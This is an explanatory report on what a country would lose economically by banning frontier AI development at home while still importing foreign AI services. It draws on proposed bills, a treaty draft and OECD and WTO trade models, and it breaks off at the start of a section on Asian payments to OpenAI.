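# Importing frontier AI services after a domestic ban on developing them

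## What would the ban forbid, and what could still be bought?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can train one, and most of them are in the United States or China. People elsewhere mostly pay those companies for access. A country that feared where the technology was heading could ban the training of frontier models on its territory and still let its firms, hospitals and citizens use models that foreign companies train. No country has tried this. The cost would depend on how much of AI's economic benefit comes from using the models rather than making them, and on how secure the foreign supply is.

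Whether an ordinary business could keep its AI subscription depends first on the wording of the law, because campaigners and legislators use the word "ban" for measures with very different effects.

### Training, running and renting a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on a large amount of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, and it does not change the weights.

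Training a model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and inference takes about two per weight for every token it handles. For a model with 70 billion weights, a thousand-token answer needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, which one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, could in principle perform in a seventh of a second. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 200 years of that chip's time. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips at once, which a government has some hope of finding.

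Fine-tuning lies in between. It means training a finished model further on a smaller body of data, for example to make it better at handling Thai legal documents. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or less than a day on the single chip. This is technically training, but a law aimed at frontier development might have no reason to restrict it.

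A customer can get access to a model in two main ways. The usual one is hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers. Hosted access includes consumer subscriptions, programming interfaces and enterprise agreements bundled with cloud computing, according to *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026), a paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. In each case, the provider trains, hosts, updates and governs the model, and can change the price or withdraw the service.

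The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A firm that has downloaded them can run and fine-tune the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. But the firm has to find the chips and engineers, and the best open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones.

### Four possible laws

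A legislature can forbid developing frontier models, deploying them (offering or running them in the country) or using them at all. Four combinations of these bans matter here. The answers below concern only frontier models; ordinary software and weaker AI would stay legal under all four.

| Law | Subscribe to a foreign model? | Run foreign weights at home? | Fine-tune those weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
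| Ban on development only | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the law counts fine-tuning as development |
| Ban on development and deployment | No lawful seller in the country | No | Pointless, since nobody could lawfully run the result |
| Ban on development, with conditional imports | Yes, if the regulator has approved the model | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on whether approval covers modified versions |
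| Ban on development, deployment and use | No | No | No |

The main difficulty with a development-only ban is defining "development". If it means any change to a model's weights, the ban stops a hospital from adapting a foreign model to its own records. If it means training runs above some number of operations, nearly all adaptation stays legal, but the threshold has to account for a developer that could build a frontier model by adding a great deal of training to strong foreign weights instead of starting from scratch.

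Under a ban on development and deployment, a foreign company could not lawfully offer its frontier model in the country, but a customer who reached the service through an overseas subsidiary might commit no offence. A ban on use would cover that customer, but the authorities would have to police millions of customers instead of a few suppliers.

Allowing imports on conditions seems moderate and resembles how countries treat foreign medicines, but a hosted model is awkward to license because its provider can change it overnight. The regulator must decide whether to approve a version, a company or a set of safety practices. With open weights, the file never changes, but there may be no company to hold the licence, so the regulator has to regulate whoever runs the copy.

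Quach and Huang propose a "ladder of control over AI capability", from a public interface up to a domestically trained model. The kinds of access already described fit on such a scale in roughly this order:

1. A public app or subscription, on the provider's terms.
2. A programming interface or enterprise contract, on which a firm can build its own products while the model stays with the provider.
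3. Open weights on computers rented from a foreign cloud company.
4. Open weights on computers inside the country.
5. Open weights that a domestic firm has fine-tuned.
6. A model that a domestic developer has trained from the beginning.

A development-only ban removes only the sixth rung, and only for frontier models, unless the drafters define training so carelessly that it removes the fifth as well. Most countries have nothing on the sixth rung to lose. Quach and Huang point out that a domestic model requires large, sustained spending with no assurance of frontier performance. They want countries to make their dependence "productive, diversified, measurable, and reversible", rather than pursue self-sufficiency or accept dependence passively. A ban limits reversibility, because a country with no right to train a frontier model can retreat from hosted access to open weights but can't go further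 up while the law stands.

### Bills and treaties on the table

None of the best-known proposals bans only development. The most prominent is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with the same aim in the United States and Britain.

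The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that this covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains, as well as any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, would stop at once and could resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and regulations in place. From then on, the department would have to charter every company that builds or sells advanced AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

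The word "sells" matters for imports because, on this description, a foreign company that sells in the United States would need a charter even if it never trained anything there. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary from before the bill's release, includes no exemption for foreign services. Sanders and Casar do want the United States to use agreements and export controls to press other countries to stop superintelligence everywhere.

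The bill's strictest layer covers what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid any person to develop, possess, fund or deploy, internally or externally, a system with even one of six listed traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that models already on the market can do this and can also hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the leading laboratories' present products. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expresses enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs. Both accounts can be right, since much useful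 AI is far from the frontier.

Under the bill's reported wording, foreign frontier services would not automatically remain legal. An American firm that downloaded and ran foreign weights with a listed trait would both possess and deploy the system, and the weights' foreign origin would not exempt it. A firm that only subscribed would possess no weights, and the published accounts leave open whether using a rented model internally counts as "deploying" it. Its foreign supplier would be deploying the model externally and would need at least American approval. In terms of the four laws, the bill combines a ban on developing and deploying the most dangerous systems with conditional access to those that are merely advanced.

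Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law could come much closer to a development-only ban, because it would target a way of making models. But when asked how it would work, Casar referred back to the broader bill.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, bases its proposed ban on training. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have every member state forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar figure. The draft counts fine-tuning as training, and it treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as "post-training", with a lower cap of 10^23. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance to a new international agency,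 but could carry out smaller runs without asking anyone.

These limits would still allow ordinary adaptation of existing models, but not large efforts to make an old model much more capable. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At full theoretical speed, those chips would take about 45 minutes to complete the Thai legal fine-tune described earlier, about a week to perform 10^22 operations, and about two years to perform 10^24.

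Existing models could also still be used, within limits. The articles on monitoring distinguish "permitted inference" from prohibited training, and let the agency restrict the speed of chips or the connections between them so that inspectors can tell the two apart. If inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the hardware off. A hospital could therefore lose access to an existing model if the monitoring were not good enough, even though the draft is not meant to take the model away.

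The draft is much harsher on non-members. Sales of AI chips to them would face a presumption of denial, so they would struggle to expand the data centres where they run open-weight models. The chip articles would not block subscriptions to AI services run from a member's monitored data centre, because they restrict hardware and a subscription transfers none. A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against its hardware.

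The treaty also changes which models can be imported. If only one country bans development, it can still buy each new foreign model as it appears. If all the leading countries join the treaty and obey it, no new frontier models appear, and buyers everywhere are limited to existing models and the small models the caps allow. Evidence about the economics of importing successive frontier models does not apply to that case.

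The campaign group ControlAI proposes a different ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that each country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others. They oppose unilateral bans on its "precursors", which they say include computing power and current AI systems. They want those limited through international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. A country that stopped training frontier models by itself would be going against their advice.

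Part of Leahy and Alfour's reasoning is that giving up precursors means giving up scientific and economic benefits, and they mention AI's role in software and mathematics. That holds for a law that forbids use, but under a development-only ban, programmers and mathematicians could keep using foreign models. The remaining losses would be the benefits of being the producer and the military and diplomatic strength that Leahy and Alfour also have in mind. Their agreement could restrict importers too, since its possible penalties include sanctions and tariffs on countries that automate too much of their economy. These would apply to heavy users whether or not they trained any models.

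Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would have done the reverse, restricting trade with one country while leaving American companies free to train any models they liked at home. According to BitDegree's *New US Bill Could Ban AI Trade with China*, it aimed to restrict the exchange of AI technology between the two countries, with fines of up to $100 million, loss of federal contracts and up to 20 years in prison. Critics warned that it could harm open-source development, which relies on people freely reusing published work. Hawley was concerned with where a technology comes from and who gets it, whereas a development ban with open imports treats making the models at home as the danger and buying them from abroad as tolerable. A country that adopted both kinds of law would lose its own frontier models and some of the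 foreign substitutes.

### Three starting points

The loss from a ban is the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it. For most countries, the United States is the wrong comparison, because they would not have built an AI industry like the American one even without a ban.

If foreign supply stays the same, the expected cost of a development-only ban is roughly p × G, where p is the probability that the country would host a frontier developer without the ban, and G is what hosting one would be worth beyond the gains from using foreign models. With invented numbers, if G is $20 billion a year, the expected cost is $400 million a year when p is 2 percent and $18 billion a year when p is 90 percent.

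A country with no frontier developer has a small p. It already imports its frontier AI and would continue to do so with or without the ban. Much of Southeast Asia is in this position, and Quach and Huang cite an estimate that imports could meet up to 78 percent of AI demand in net-importing economies. By adopting the ban, such a country mainly gives up the option of developing frontier AI later.

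In a country with one or a few developers at or near the frontier, as France has in Mistral, a ban would force those developers to stop their largest training runs or move them abroad, and some of the engineers would presumably move too. Businesses there could still buy from the same foreign suppliers, so the loss would fall mostly on the production side. Its size would depend on how well the developers would have done against much larger rivals.

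For the country that hosts the leaders, p is already 1, but the formula also fails because it assumes that foreign models would stay as good and as plentiful as before. The United States supplies many of the models that other countries import, so an American ban would change what is on sale abroad, including what Americans could import.

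## How much of the productivity gain comes from using AI rather than making it?

If nearly all of AI's productivity gain comes from use, a country could give up developing AI without making its hospitals and factories any less efficient. G, the extra value of hosting a frontier developer, would then consist mainly of profits, tax and strategic advantages. But if a developer also makes the firms around it better at using AI, the ban would also lower productivity across the whole economy.

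### Adoption without a frontier developer

Several countries without an AI developer are well ahead of the United States on the broadest measure of AI use, which suggests that people don't need a developer nearby to make good use of AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st, at 31.3 percent.

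Microsoft released a newer edition, for the second quarter, on 21 September 2026. Most of the second-quarter figures below come from Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026). The American, Norwegian and Irish figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the French figure comes from Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026).

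| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Norway | 46.4% | 48.6% | nearly 50% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | nearly 50% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
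| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

(For the UAE's second quarter, IT之家 gives 70.1 percent instead of 73.3. That is the first-quarter figure, so it is probably a slip.)

Microsoft has no direct count of AI users, so it estimates how many there are. Its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) starts with the share of users in the company's own data who engage with AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that these data cover more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft then scales the share to the whole population, using estimates of how many people have a desktop computer and how much people in each country use phones relative to desktops. Any error in the phone ratio therefore makes the result wrong too, which matters most where people mainly go online by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults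 who use generative AI* (2026) adds that some countries are given a regional average, and that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The measure is also a weak indicator of AI use at work, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Nam notes that users in richer countries more often use AI for shopping, information searches and feedback, and little of that would appear in productivity statistics.

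The two countries at the top of the table, and France, don't clearly show how a country that only imports AI would do. France has Mistral, and the UAE trains its own models, although Microsoft, as quoted by NE Herald, judged that these had not yet reached the technological frontier. Norway and Ireland are better evidence, because neither has a company anywhere near the frontier. In the first quarter, both were about 17 percentage points ahead of the United States. Ireland's lead may partly reflect its many European headquarters of American technology companies, whose staff presumably use AI more than most people do. Norway has nothing on that scale.

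So a country doesn't need a frontier developer to reach high everyday use of AI. A ranking can't show whether Norwegians would use AI even more if they had one, because Norway is also rich and well connected, and many Norwegians read English.

Business surveys come closer to measuring productivity, and the United States does better in them. The best compilation is in *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at Harvard's Growth Lab and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2024 about 14 percent of European firms reported using AI in some way, compared with 9 percent of American firms. But only about 3 percent of European firms used it in their core business, meaning to produce what they sell, compared with 4 percent of American firms. On this stricter measure Ireland leads the OECD at about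 7 percent, and the United States, Israel and South Korea are also near the top. The OECD average is 4 percent, and Mexico is at about 0.2 percent.

Ireland thus does well on both measures, while the United States' position depends heavily on which one is used. Business adoption of AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, which imports most of its frontier AI.

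These numbers are rough. Filippucci and colleagues had to predict adoption for countries without comparable surveys, and they predicted 0.04 percent for India. Several less formal surveys put adoption in India and China about 50 percent above the American level, so Filippucci and colleagues also ran a version with 9.3 percent for both countries, which is more than 200 times their prediction for India.

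### What goes into the OECD estimate

Filippucci and colleagues convert adoption into income in two steps. First they estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each sector of each country over ten years:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

Estimates of the gain per task come from experiments that compare workers with and without an AI tool. These found improvements of 14 percent in customer service, around 40 to 45 percent in professional writing and business consulting, and 56 percent in coding. Filippucci and colleagues average the three most precise results and use 30 percent throughout.

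A task counts as exposed if a 2023 language model could help a worker do it at least 50 percent faster. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 20 percent in India to 40 percent in Luxembourg. Including tasks that would need extra software built around the model raises the range to roughly 30 to 60 percent.

They assume that AI adoption will follow the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, slow at first and then fast. Ten years after each became easy to use, electricity had reached 23 percent of American firms, computers and the internet had reached 40 percent of firms, and mobile phones had reached 60 percent of individuals. The central scenario follows the path of computers and the internet.

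In finance, 48 percent of tasks are exposed on the narrower definition. If a country's adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity grows by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or about 5.8 percent over the decade. In a country where banks may rent the same American model but adoption rises by only 5 points, the gain is 0.7 percent.

In the second step, Filippucci and colleagues feed these sector gains into a model of world trade covering 76 countries and 45 sectors to calculate how prices, exports and incomes adjust. They then multiply the income gains by 1.5, because more productive economies tend to attract more investment. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, depending on the country, or between 1 and 10 percent of income after ten years. The annual range is 0.03 to 0.4 points if adoption is slow and AI's reach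 stays narrow, and 0.2 to 1.2 points if adoption is fast.

The United States is near the top for projected productivity gains from AI, but so are Switzerland and Luxembourg, which have large banking sectors and no frontier AI developer. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Most of the difference between countries comes from how widely they adopt AI, and less comes from their mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, instead of about 0.1.

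Filippucci and colleagues deliberately leave the production of AI out of their equation, so their estimate does not show that making AI contributes nothing to productivity. They reason that competition among developers will pass the benefits on to users through low prices, at least over ten years and unless strong monopolies emerge. The estimate shows how large a gain is available from use alone, under assumptions that fit an importing country as well as any other. However, a supplier that charged enough could take part of that gain.

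The size of the gain is much less certain than its source. Gains in experiments don't automatically carry over to firms, and Filippucci and colleagues cite research finding that few companies have moved beyond pilot projects. They also cite firm-level studies, used in an early Goldman Sachs forecast, that found about 2.6 percent additional productivity growth a year for workers at adopting firms. None of this research compares countries with and without an AI developer.

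On the other hand, the central estimates may well be too low, at least in software, because the exposure ratings describe what language models could do in 2023, before AI agents became common in software work. Microsoft counted 83,000 agent-assisted pull requests, or proposed code changes, on the software platform GitHub in May 2025, and 2.3 million in March 2026. A larger gain per task would raise the value of using AI in every country that adopts it, including importers.

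### When one country stops using AI

Part of each country's gain comes from other countries' use of AI. When foreign firms become more productive, their goods get cheaper, and so do domestic products made with foreign parts. Filippucci and colleagues therefore split the income gain into three components:

- The domestic contribution, from productivity gains in the country's own industries.
- The foreign contribution, from cheaper imports.
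- The allocation effect, which is what the country gains or loses as its producers win or lose customers to foreign competitors.

The foreign contribution can make up half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in Latin America. A government might therefore be tempted to skip AI altogether and rely on cheaper imports.

To test that idea, Filippucci and colleagues reran the model for each country in turn, assuming that country adopted no AI while every other country did. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, as did Luxembourg, which had one of the largest gains in the central scenario.

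Cheaper imports don't make up for not using AI, because a country has to pay for them by selling something. Consider a British insurer that uses no AI. Its costs fall slightly because imported software and services are a little cheaper. Its foreign competitors use AI, so their costs fall by much more, and the world price of insurance comes down. The British firm has to cut its price by more than its costs have fallen or lose customers, and some of its staff end up in other work. Britain then earns less from exports just as imports become cheaper. In the model, Britain and Israel lose about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness, roughly a quarter of what they gain in the central scenario.

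Exporters of oil and minerals also suffer, but for a different reason. One country's oil is much like another's, so buyers readily switch when a competitor's costs fall. Norway and Australia are therefore among the countries with marked losses from staying out.

The experiment removes the use of AI, so its figure of 0.03 points does not apply to a ban on development alone. Under such a ban, a British insurer could still subscribe to an American model, raise its productivity and match its competitors' prices. The rise in adoption in the equation would be the same as without the ban, and Britain would stay in the central scenario. The figure does apply to a law that bans development, deployment and use together, though even there it overstates the damage if weaker AI stays legal. It would also be somewhat relevant to a country whose foreign suppliers all withdrew at once.

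The same result is a reason to draft the ban carefully. A law meant to stop training that also kept firms from running or adapting foreign models would move the country part of the way from the central scenario to the one without adoption. Most of the economic damage a development ban could do to an importer would probably come from that kind of mistake.

### AI as something to buy in the WTO's model

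*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes a second model, built by economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which AI is a service. Firms shift tasks from workers to "AI services", which raises productivity. AI also makes trade cheaper. In the most favourable of four scenarios, world GDP after 15 years is 13.2 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

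WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), a presentation of the related simulations, lists their inputs. The simulations start from a projection of AI-related productivity growth in the United States. The economists adjust this by occupation, according to how much of the work AI can do, and then by country, according to its mix of occupations and the quality of its digital infrastructure. They also add cuts in trade costs, taken partly from a business survey, such as a 25.5 percent fall in translation costs. The listed inputs that determine a country's productivity gain do not include whether it trains any models.

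The presentation compares three scenarios:

| Scenario | What changes | Rise in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | Countries with poor digital infrastructure stay behind, and high-skilled workers gain most | 12.0% |
| Policy catch-up | Lagging countries close half of the infrastructure gap, and medium-skilled workers gain most | 12.2% |
| Technology catch-up | As in policy catch-up, and every region also approaches the best region's productivity in tasks done with AI | 13.2% |

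The world total hardly changes between the first two scenarios, but Bekkers and colleagues find that low- and middle-income economies capture a larger part of the gain if they improve their infrastructure and use AI across the economy. In the last scenario, which adds another percentage point, a country could approach the best region's productivity by building better AI at home or by renting the same models and learning to use them well. The simulation doesn't distinguish between the two.

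Spread over 15 years, the WTO figures equal about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, towards the upper end of the OECD's range. The two are only loosely comparable because the WTO figure is for world output and includes the effect of cheaper trade. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams drew on the same kind of research into which tasks AI can speed up. Filippucci and colleagues say their results are closest to those of Aghion and Bunel, whose projection is the WTO's starting point.

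Quach and Huang cite an estimate that imports could meet up to 78 percent of AI demand in net-importing economies. This estimate covers where AI services come from, not how much a country uses them. A country that imports 78 percent of its AI services would see little growth if few of its firms use AI, and much growth only if total use is very large. A ban on development would not reduce a country's use from very large to very small.

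In the WTO simulations, income from capital rises by 17 to 18 percent, while wages rise by about 3 to 7 percent depending on skill. An importing economy whose AI capital belongs to foreigners would therefore gain less in income than in output.

### What a local developer might add

Neither model rules out that a developer raises productivity in the firms around it, most directly by leading more of them to adopt AI. If half of a country's tasks are exposed, the OECD equation implies that one extra percentage point of adoption raises output by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.01, or 0.15 percent. With the allowance for investment, the gain is a little over 0.2 percent, or about $1.1 billion a year in an economy with an income of $500 billion. A developer whose presence led one more firm in every hundred to build AI into its core business would therefore be quite valuable to the country even if it never made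 a profit, but it is much less clear that developers have this effect.

Having a domestic developer could increase a country's gains from using AI through early access, since the developer's neighbours and partners might get new models before foreign customers do. Suppose AI adds 0.5 points a year to a country's growth and its firms receive each new model six months late. The country's income would then be about 0.25 percent lower than it could have been for as long as the delay lasted. The six-month delay is hypothetical, and Filippucci and colleagues don't estimate a real one because they assume the technology is available worldwide. The argument also works only if the developer is at the frontier. If the best model is American, a French bank with a French developer next door still has to wait for the American release.

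The argument from skills is stronger. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge. Firms differ greatly in this, and an AI subscription does little for a company whose records are on paper or whose managers can't tell which jobs to hand over to it. Filippucci and colleagues found that business adoption of AI correlates with a country's digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation. A frontier laboratory would plausibly add to the last two, since its engineers change jobs, start companies and teach.

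But the link they found is with skills and innovation across a whole country, and a frontier laboratory employs a tiny fraction of the workforce. The link also doesn't establish which way causation runs. Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. Microsoft puts the share of people with basic digital skills at 48 percent in the "Global South", against 70 percent in the "Global North", and about a third of people in the South have no internet access. A frontier laboratory would do little to improve basic digital skills or internet access.

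Some historical evidence supports the objection. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. The effect in Europe was much smaller, even though European firms could buy the same machines. The country that led in making the technology also gained most from using it. The research that Filippucci and colleagues cite attributes the gap to slower adoption in Europe, including in services such as retail, and they mention stricter labour regulation as a possible reason why European firms reorganised less. If slower adoption was the cause, more European chipmakers would not have closed the gap. Still, American shops may have adopted computers faster partly because the people who made them were close by, and no experiment can rule that out.

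Knowledge also spreads from firm to firm. Filippucci and colleagues estimate a slightly different effect, assuming that a firm learns about AI from its foreign suppliers. For each sector, they take the inputs bought from each country with higher AI adoption, as a share of the sector's output, and multiply that share by the difference in adoption rates. If a sector's inputs from such a country equal 20 percent of its output and the adoption gap is 5 percentage points, its exposure is 1 percentage point. A parameter, β, determines how much extra adoption this exposure produces.

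The size of the extra gains depends on β. When the researchers set it to match earlier findings on how patenting spreads between countries, the extra gains were small, with the largest rise in adoption in Mexico. When they made the effect about six times stronger, Mexico's income gain tripled, and several countries in Central and Eastern Europe gained an additional 30 to 40 percent. They did not base the stronger value on a measurement. They chose it so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the slowest European countries, which seemed more realistic to them.

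Importers keep these spillovers. Mexican firms learn from American suppliers by trading with them, regardless of whether Mexican law allows training runs, and foreign-owned subsidiaries can likewise pick up AI from their parent companies. The estimate therefore weakens the claim that a country needs its own developer in order to learn. It doesn't measure whether firms would learn more from a nearby domestic developer than from a foreign one, so that part of the objection is supported only by its plausibility.

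A local developer's most obvious advantage is in language, but that is also where recent evidence least supports the need for one. American models used to be much worse in Japanese than in English. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 percent in English and about 50 percent in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge, while the later GPT-4o scored 89 and 80 percent. On a harder version, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. AI use in Japan grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In South Korea, it rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean.

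The timing fits the idea that foreign developers can serve other languages well enough to bring in new users, but it doesn't prove it. Japan's government introduced policies to promote AI in the same period, South Korea has its own developers, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in crediting American models. Language is also not the only barrier. Even after test scores in the two languages had drawn level, only 24.7 percent of working-age people in Japan used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家, well below the American share.

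Japan and South Korea are also large, rich markets that any AI company would want to serve. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Thai or Norwegian. AI use in Thailand has still grown by 36 percent since the first half of 2025. Foreign companies may never find it worthwhile to adapt a model to a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, in which case somebody local will have to do it. A ban with a sensible threshold would still let them fine-tune an open-weight model.

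## What income is lost by buying AI instead of making it?

A country that buys its frontier AI abroad goes without the income a domestic developer would earn. Suppose a British insurer pays an American developer $10 million a year and saves $30 million in staff time. Britain is $20 million better off, and $10 million goes to the United States. If the developer were British, it would receive the $10 million but spend most of it on imported chips, electricity and engineers who could have done other useful work. Britain would be richer only by what remained after those costs. So a country's payments for foreign AI are usually larger than the income it loses by not making its own.

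### What leaves and what never arrives

If Britain banned frontier AI development, its gross domestic product (GDP) would fall by more than its national income. GDP measures what a country produces within its borders, whoever owns the companies. National income measures what its residents receive, including their profits from abroad but excluding profits that go to foreign owners. Google DeepMind's researchers in London add to British GDP and pay British income tax, but the profits from their work belong to the shareholders of DeepMind's American parent, Alphabet.

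The payment that leaves an importing country is its AI import bill, meaning what it pays foreign suppliers for AI services in a year. Under a ban, some other income never arrives:

- the developer's profits, to the extent that residents would have owned the company
- the extra pay of its staff, compared with what they earn in other jobs
- corporate tax, including tax on the profits of foreign shareholders
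- capital gains for founders, employees and early investors.

Only part of the profit counts as a loss, because investors who can't put money into a domestic AI company can earn a normal return elsewhere. They lose the rent, which is the profit above what competition would allow.

Counting both the profits and the capital gains from AI companies as lost income would count the same money twice, because a company's value is mostly investors' estimate of its future profits. The capital gains alone look large. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when its shares start trading.

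A domestic AI developer might pay little corporate tax for years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports that loss on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter. A company making such losses owes little tax on profits, although its staff pay tax on their salaries. If all its shareholders lived in one small country, their savings would subsidise AI users elsewhere.

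A country without a developer, such as Norway, pays for imported AI with or without a ban, so this spending reduces its gains from AI but isn't a cost of the ban. France differs slightly because closing Mistral's frontier work would move some customers to foreign suppliers and might weaken price competition a little.

### How users and innovators split the benefit

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) is the standard benchmark for how much of a new technology's value its makers keep. When an innovation makes something cheaper to produce, the innovation's owner can hold the price above the new cost for a while and keep the difference. Rivals then copy or surpass the innovation, and the price falls towards cost.

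Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit of an innovation in its first year. He assumed that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year, which brings it to roughly 2.6 percent after five years. He estimated the share over the whole life of an innovation at about 2.2 percent, and other versions of the calculation gave 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

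This does not mean that an importer keeps 98 percent of AI's value, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, while an importer's bill also covers the supplier's chips, power, salaries and ordinary profit. The method is also unreliable across borders. It compares American productivity with American profits, but some benefits of American inventions went abroad, and some American productivity growth came from foreign inventions. Nordhaus could not tell which way this distorted the result.

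A small share of the gains from AI can also be a lot of money for a small country, because developers collect it from customers all over the world. If AI raised world income by $5 trillion a year, a 2.2 percent share would be $110 billion, and a country that hosted a tenth of the industry would receive up to $11 billion. That would be a tiny fraction of income in the United States, but more than 1 percent in a $1 trillion economy.

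For generative AI itself, the best evidence concerns consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated what access is worth to the average user from the share of people who refused each amount.

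| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation needed, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation needed, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the United States | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the value of generative AI over time and put it at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

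Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion of consumer revenue in 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. On these numbers, users keep more than 90 percent of the combined total, even though the revenue is worldwide and the surplus is only American. The comparison is already out of date, because OpenAI alone now takes in about $10 billion a quarter. Quach and Huang infer that around 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumer subscriptions, which would be about $24 billion a year. The American surplus is still more than seven times that amount.

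The survey has weaknesses. Nobody actually gave up their chatbot, and people tend to demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. The average is about eleven times the median, because a minority of heavy users value the tools very highly. About 12 percent refused even $500. The study also leaves out business customers, who pay for much of the AI that matters for productivity.

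The gap between average and median valuations affects what a supplier could charge. A flat fee of $12 a month would exceed what access is worth to about half of users. But the best predictor of a high valuation is how often someone uses AI, which suppliers can see and charge for through usage limits and expensive plans. So the present split partly reflects companies' pricing choices, which they can change.

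Users in an importing country still keep the consumer surplus from AI. A student in Bangkok with a free account benefits wherever the company trained the model. Very little of this surplus appears in GDP, so a country's accounts can include the cost of its AI imports but omit much of their benefit to users.

### What twelve Asian economies pay OpenAI

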